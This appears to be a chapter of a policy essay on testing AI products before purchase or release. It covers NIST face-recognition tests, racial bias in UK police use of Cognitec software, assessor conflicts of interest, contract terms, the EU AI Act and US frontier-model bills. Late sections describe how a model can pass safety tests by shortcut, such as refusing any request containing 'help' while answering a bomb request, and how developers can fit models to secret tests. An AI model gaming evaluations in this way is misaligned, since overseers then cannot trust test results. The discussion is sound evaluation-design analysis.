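A government laboratory can test a product once for many buyers, who would otherwise each need their own experts. The US standards institute NIST has long done this for face recognition. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers using photographs it doesn't share with the developers. It then publishes the error rates of each named product. Some tests are one-to-one, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In others, it searches for one person among many.

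NIST repeats the tests as developers submit new versions. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that September's one-to-one results showed changes in which products led, while the differences in performance between demographic groups remained. A buyer therefore can't assume that last year's leading product is still the best, or that a leading product works equally well for everyone.

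A high position in NIST's results also doesn't show how a system will perform with a particular police force's photographs and settings. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well, and they asked Britain's National Physical Laboratory to find out how well it worked in police use.

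The laboratory later tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software, which police forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and the software looks for similar faces among photographs police took of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million such photographs, and police run around 25,000 searches a month.

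The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers put one photograph of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. They then searched the database using other photographs of the volunteers. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer was in the database, so the software should have found them. In another 3,914, the testers had left out the volunteer's photograph, so any match was false. Because the testers knew the right answer to every search, they could measure both missed matches and false ones, which the police could not do in New York's subway pilot.

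The software gives each possible match a similarity score and can leave out those below a chosen threshold. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns somebody even when the right person isn't in the database. The next table shows the results at five thresholds. The last four columns give the share of searches that produced a false match when the person was not in the database.

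| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black person was more than 100 times as likely as a search for a white person to produce a false match. Nearly all the false matches for Black people came from searches for women, where the rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for men. At 0.90 the software produced no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and only 87% of the Black ones. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs. Compared with 0.80, it loses fewer than two correct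 matches in 100 and removes more than 90% of the false ones.

The people at risk from a false match are those in the database who resemble the person police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false top matches.

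The test probably makes the software look better than it is in practice. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, but security camera pictures often aren't. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### How police used the results

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. Based on the laboratory's figures, this implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the current threshold.

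Their investigation found that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

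The council measured a loss of 10,500 possible matches a month, but not how many of them were correct. Some must have been false, and in the laboratory's test even a threshold of 0.90 kept more than nine in ten of the correct matches. But blurred pictures may get low scores even when the match is right, so the higher threshold could have removed many more correct matches than the test suggests. The council could have checked this by taking a few hundred old cases in which other evidence had identified the person in the picture and repeating the searches at both thresholds.

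The Home Office's main defence is that the software only suggests matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at them, and police must find other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

The government asked the police inspectorate to examine how police used retrospective facial recognition in practice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reports that in November the inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence. Others did not always look for enough supporting evidence, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted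 blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Human review reduces the harm from false matches, but laboratory error rates can't show by how much.

The same issue could arise under the American memorandum. An agency might argue that a face search is not high-impact because officers treat a match only as a lead, not as a "principal basis" for any decision. The British inspection shows why an agency should check how its officers actually use matches before accepting that argument.

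The tests led to changes. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm after independent testing, and says police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes a test of an algorithm from the company Idemia that the department intends to use in a new national face-matching service. In November 2026, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

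But police had already been searching the database by face for about a decade before the 2024 findings, and the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had found more false positives among women than men. In a statement from their association, APCC (2025), police and crime commissioners objected that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Upgrading the existing software might also have fixed the problem more cheaply than buying a new product. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had since reached version 5.9 and that, according to its marketing manager, upgrades had significantly reduced the bias. The Home Office could have asked the laboratory to test that claim on the same photographs.

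### Who pays the assessor

A buyer who can't test a product may rely on an outside assessor, but the assessor often works for the vendor. Dudley (2026) describes this problem in cloud computing in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. The US government uses supposedly independent assessors to verify the security of cloud services, but these assessors are paid by the companies they assess.

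An assessor chosen by the vendor can produce overly favourable results without being dishonest. A vendor that can choose among several assessors has good reason to pick the most lenient, so a strict one may lose business. The vendor may also influence what the assessor tests and which findings become public. The FTC alleged that Evolv influenced both when its weapons scanner was tested.

Having the buyer pay for testing removes the vendor's influence but can create another conflict. The Home Office commissioned the face recognition tests and had also procured the software. There is no sign that it influenced the results, which were embarrassing for it, but the public did not see them until December 2025. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025), which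 called the delay disappointing. The internal reviewer that M-25-21 requires is even less independent, because that person works for the agency that wants to use the system.

Public bodies could avoid much of this by ensuring that whoever pays for an assessment doesn't control it. Vendors could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and a body such as the GovAI Coalition could choose the assessor and the test cases. The assessor's contract could also fix the publication date, so that it is settled before anyone knows the results. If the Home Office had agreed to publish within 90 days, the public would have known about the bias by the end of 2024. Vendors would still need a chance to correct factual errors, but a few weeks should be enough.

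### What a buyer without technical staff can demand

A small town can run a useful test without understanding how a product works. Suppose it wants software that checks whether building applications are complete. It could take 200 recent applications that its staff have already checked, run them through the software and count how often its results match theirs. At ten minutes each, this would take about 33 hours. If the software gets 180 right, its accuracy on similar applications is probably between 85% and 94%.

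The applications should be recent because the developer may have trained the software on older ones. One vendor in the FactSheet study had trained a permit tool on past files from local governments. M-25-21 recommends checking that vendors haven't used the test data to build their systems. Staff should also review every case where they and the software disagree, since the staff may have been wrong. If a mistake would be especially harmful, such as overlooking a missing fire exit, the town should include extra applications with that problem. With only three such applications in the sample, it would learn little about how often the software misses the problem.

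A contract can then use the results to settle who pays if the product fails. Hempfield's school district got a refund for a gun detector that disappointed it, but a refund clause works best when it names the test and the pass mark. Suppose a vendor advertises 95% accuracy and the town asks for a refund if the software gets fewer than 180 of the 200 applications right. A product that really is 95% accurate would almost never fail, while one that is 80% accurate almost always would. The pass mark should be somewhat below the advertised accuracy, because a product whose accuracy exactly matches the pass mark, here 90%, would fail nearly half the time. If a vendor refuses such terms, the town should ask why, since the reason may be something other than a weak product, such as doubts about the quality of the town's records.

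A refund doesn't help people whom an AI system has already harmed, so a public body should test the system before it affects any decisions. A town, for example, can run the software alongside its staff for a month and not act on the results until it has counted the errors.

An end date helps with problems that appear later. If a contract lapses after a year unless the town renews it, somebody has to decide whether the software is worth keeping, as Amsterdam had to when its pilot ended. A contract that renews automatically can continue for years without anyone looking at the error rate. The town also needs to be able to leave its vendor. M-25-21 advises federal agencies to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor, and to keep the rights to their own data. A free or cheap introductory offer can create the same dependence, so the contract should state what the price will be after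 the offer ends.

The contract should also require the vendor to announce significant updates and let the town repeat its test before they take effect. The town can reuse its 200 applications if it hasn't given the vendor the answers, and it can add new ones each year. Repeating the test would take much less work than designing it.

A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with one small town, but public bodies can act together. M-25-21 tells federal agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that local governments share their experiences of products. If 20 towns each tested the same software on 100 applications, they would have 2,000 results, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 1.5 percentage points. They would also see whether the software worked much worse in some towns than others. The GovAI Coalition could publish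 these results beside each vendor's FactSheet so that later buyers could see them before signing.

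## Proposals to require approval before release

Under premarket approval, nobody could sell or release an AI system until an authority had accepted the evidence that it works as claimed. A public body can refuse to buy an untested system, but that doesn't stop the developer from selling it to someone else. Most proposals for premarket approval of AI borrow from how the United States regulates drugs.

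### How drug approval works

Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. In 1962 Congress added a requirement to show that the drug works. It did so after thalidomide, which doctors had prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Thalidomide was not on sale in the United States at the time, because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking the company for more evidence.

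In a study of the FDA, the AI Now Institute explains that approval depends on "end points", the outcomes that show whether a drug works. FDA staff and the company agree on these for the clinical trials. The FDA then has to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, since a drug that often causes severe nausea might be acceptable for treating cancer but not for a mild headache. Some end points are surrogates, which stand in for an outcome that takes longer to measure. For example, a trial can show that a tumour has shrunk long before it can show that the cancer has gone into remission.

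AI developers rely on surrogates too. A sepsis alarm's AUROC is at best a surrogate for the number of lives it saves. If Epic had needed to agree on an end point with a regulator first, it could not have decided alone how to define sepsis and what cut-off time to use.

Timing is another advantage of the drug model. AI Now finds that the FDA's powers are strongest before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs the agency's permission, and much weaker afterwards. Drug companies also have a reason not to mislead the agency, because they usually come back to it with other products.

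### From drugs to algorithms

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency for software similar to the US Food and Drug Administration in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The agency would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, and could keep some of them off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. Tutt thought lawsuits and criminal penalties would not be enough to deal with the harm complex algorithms cause.

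In 2023 the advocacy groups AI Now, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center published the "Zero Trust AI Governance" framework. It calls for a similar shift in the burden of proof, saying that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The drug standard also requires proof that a product works. AI Now's later study of the FDA addresses this requirement, criticising AI companies for relying on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, because this looks for dangers but doesn't show that the system works.

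In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, holds developers responsible for proving that their systems "perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner", citing Raji and colleagues' 2022 paper on functionality. But it calls mandatory certification of every AI system impractical. Trail of Bits, a company that commented, argued that definitions of AI are so broad that a general licensing scheme would interfere with ordinary software. NTIA saw more promise in voluntary certification by independent bodies, and noted that some commenters strongly supported licensing the riskiest models.

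### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union already has a law that requires evidence before sale, although its rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. Under the AI Act of 2024, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name has to carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company has to:

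- test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose
- document the design, the training data and the test results, including the expected accuracy for the groups of people on whom customers will use the system
- state the accuracy in the instructions for use
- manage known risks, keep automatic logs and make it possible for people to oversee the system

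Who checks all this depends on the kind of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and deciding on welfare | The company itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain biometric uses, such as searching for a face in a database | The company itself if it fully follows approved European standards, otherwise an independent body | 2 December 2027 |
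| AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices | Usually an independent body | 2 August 2028 |

A company that assesses itself signs a declaration that the system complies. It must keep the documents for ten years in case the authorities ask for them. The authorities can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. So for most of the listed uses, the Act requires evidence before sale but not approval. This resembles the American duty to substantiate advertising claims, except that a company can't avoid the Act's requirement by making no claims.

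Under the Act, Amsterdam's welfare model would probably have counted as high-risk, and the city would have assessed its own work. The Act might still have helped by requiring the city to replace its loose conditions with thresholds set before the tests. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the city could have chosen a lenient threshold. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for describing the evaluation of AI systems only in general terms.

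European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details, but their work ran late, which was a main reason for postponing the rules. The rules were originally due to cover the listed uses in August 2026 and the products a year later. Because of the postponement, a company can sell hiring software in Europe without a conformity assessment until December 2027. The delay would be easier to defend if companies had to publish any test results they already have in the meantime.

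### American proposals since 2025

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, and that the US federal government later opposed even state attempts to regulate them. Since then, members of Congress have proposed several ways to test such models before release.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill covering AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. A developer that released a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

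The bill would not require a system to pass any test before release, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as premarket approval. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could release the system whatever its findings. The tests would mainly inform Congress, which would get a plan for permanent rules within 360 days. Testing first and setting rules later is sensible if nobody yet knows what a good pass mark would be, but it would leave the public unprotected in the meantime.

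*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that existed by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, since a developer would need permission before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

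In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body to examine the most advanced models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

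| Proposal | Who tests | What could block a model | What the tests are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Refusing to take part, but not a bad result | Measuring risk |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Lack of government approval | Safety |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | A government order against a dangerous model | Safety, without binding federal standards |
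| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Failing government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Safety |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded experts under government oversight | Review before release, and a power to slow the industry | Safety |
| Amodei | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | A government order against risky training | Safety |

Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI draft, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But none of the six proposals centres on whether a model does what its developer says it can. Only the drug model combines outside approval with proof that the product works. The European law covers accuracy but lets most companies judge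 their own evidence, while the MONITOR Act would require outside review focused on danger.

There is a reason to put danger first for frontier models. If a coding assistant is useless, its buyers will find out and lose some money, whereas a model that helps someone attack a power station harms people who never chose to use it. But many other systems are unsafe when they don't work, such as a weapons scanner that misses knives or a fraud detector that accuses honest people. The SAFE AI draft would address part of this problem by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

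### Who would do the reviewing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier federal plan, warns that a rule requiring approval before release is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Suppose five laboratories each submit a model every two months, and each review takes one team 30 days. CAISI would then have 30 reviews to do a year, and one team could finish about 12. With fewer than three teams, it would have to delay safe models or approve some without a proper review.

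Some supporters of the original FRONTIER Act want private organisations to verify AI systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, favours a competitive market of independent verifiers because the technology moves faster than the law. Competition could bring in expertise that the government lacks, but developers who choose their own verifiers have the same reason as other vendors to pick lenient ones. Hassabis's body would face a similar conflict of interest because the industry would fund it. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five laboratories to test.

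The SAFE AI draft avoids private verifiers, but apart from the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The laboratories would release many new models in that time. Congress could fund CAISI to start testing before the duties begin.

### Would approval protect the largest companies?

In comments to NTIA, Engine, which represents start-ups, warned that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established firms. Requests for regulation from those firms can easily arouse suspicion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

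Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft from the company was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Both critics could be right, since an established company would benefit from a weak licence that deters competitors but rarely blocks the company's own releases.

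The American bills would spare most small firms because they cover only the most advanced models. A start-up that builds a tool on somebody else's model would not need its own licence. But the bills could cover more small firms if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If prices halve every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary change the threshold only with Congress's approval.

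A threshold of 10²⁶ operations spares small firms, but it also leaves out most of the systems that have caused trouble in schools, hospitals and welfare offices. Amsterdam's welfare model and the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm, for example, were both far below it. A list of uses, like the European one, is much better at identifying systems that ordinary people depend on, but it also covers small companies.

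Approval could also delay improvements. The International Center for Law & Economics told NTIA that licensing might slow even fixes for errors in software already in use. The European law partly avoids this by requiring a new assessment only after a substantial change, much as California's rules for driverless cars do. If a system keeps learning after sale, the company can describe the expected changes in its first assessment and make them without another one. A harmful update could get through as a minor one, so the regulator would need to spot-check updates.

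### Models with no single intended use

The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes. AI Now accepts that it is hard to judge whether a general-purpose model is safe and effective when nobody knows all the ways people will use it. It points out that the FDA examines finished drugs most closely but also collects information from companies that supply the ingredients.

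The same division could work for AI. The developer of a general-purpose model would document its training data and tests, and a company that sold the model for a specific purpose would have to show that it worked for that purpose. DoNotPay, for instance, would have needed approval for its "robot lawyer", while OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was part of the service, would have supplied documents. This would put the main burden on the company that chose the purpose and could test the model for it.

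A company could still avoid the approval requirement by not naming a purpose for its system. People ask general chatbots for legal and medical advice, whether or not the developer advertises them for it. Similarly, American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat, although the manufacturer may not promote it for them. But a doctor judges whether the drug is suitable, while a person asking a chatbot about chest pain may have no one to judge the advice. A regulator could address this by basing its requirements on actual use. If a million people a week ask a chatbot for medical advice, the regulator could require its developer to submit evidence about the quality of that advice, even if the developer doesn't advertise the chatbot for that purpose.

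Dangerous abilities are easier to specify than useful ones. A regulator can test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon without listing everything else the model might do. The wide range of uses for general-purpose models is therefore a stronger objection to requiring proof that they work than to requiring tests for particular dangers.

### Can a test predict later behaviour?

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that even a well-funded regulator could not do for AI what it does for cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 35 miles per hour should also protect them in the same crash at 20, because by Newton's laws the forces are smaller. Pharmacologists can similarly explain why patients of different weights need different doses. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large language model turns a request into an answer, so a regulator can't tell which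 test requests represent other requests.

The researchers give the example of a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and none of the safe ones does, the toy can pass by refusing any request that contains that word. It may then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that a person should oversee every high-risk use, however well the system does on tests, and that low-risk products should carry warning labels.

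This is a good argument against badly chosen tests, but Stanovsky and colleagues go too far in saying that no benchmark of any size can be known to indicate future behaviour. Suppose testers take 3,000 random requests from children's real conversations with the toy, keep them secret from the developer, and find no wrong answers. They can be 95% confident that the toy gets fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests wrong, without knowing how it works. Similarly, the Swedish breast screening trial didn't need a theory of how its software reads a mammogram, and the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide didn't know how the drug damaged embryos.

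Random samples are much less useful when future requests differ from past ones. Children may start asking about something new, and a person who wants instructions for a bomb will keep rewording the request until something works. Testing can therefore provide much better evidence that the toy usually answers children correctly than that nobody can get dangerous instructions from it. This is a problem for the American proposals, which mostly need the second kind of evidence. A model that gives out the instructions during testing has clearly failed, but passing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

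Stanovsky and colleagues also argue that keeping the questions secret would not solve the problem, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will eventually fit it to the test, even if they never see the questions. If 20 useless versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. A regulator could guard against this by limiting the number of attempts and using new questions each time.

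The human oversight they propose also needs testing. They acknowledge that overseers may become a "rubber stamp", and British inspectors found that some police investigators did not know that a face-recognition match was only a lead. A developer that relies on human oversight to make its system safe should have to show that the overseers catch the mistakes. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, calls testing before release important but "not enough", and wants companies to report harmful incidents afterwards, as drug companies do to the FDA.

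### Could voluntary testing be enough?

Laboratories can voluntarily submit their models for testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) proposed that they share with CAISI any models that have important new abilities before release, so that the government could help others strengthen their cybersecurity. It argued that existing law allowed this and that laboratories would benefit by avoiding a public backlash. In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

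Voluntary testing can start at once, and evaluators can change a bad test without waiting for Congress. It is also a good way to find out which tests are worth making compulsory. But laboratories can withdraw from voluntary testing or ignore a bad result. Those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to refuse testing because they have the most to lose from it.

In September, after a series of incidents involving AI models, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent evaluations. They said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Stan (2026) reported that month on a draft Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The Foundation for American Innovation published an article calling the original FRONTIER Act,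 which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, "unusually promising". By December, the White House had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

Competition also limits how much a company will do alone. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay disclosed a delay in training. But a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, which gives it less reason to wait next time. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage by applying to every laboratory. Until there is one, laboratories could make voluntary tests more convincing by signing contracts with CAISI that set the pass mark in advance, let CAISI publish the result, and commit the laboratories to holding back any model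 that fails.
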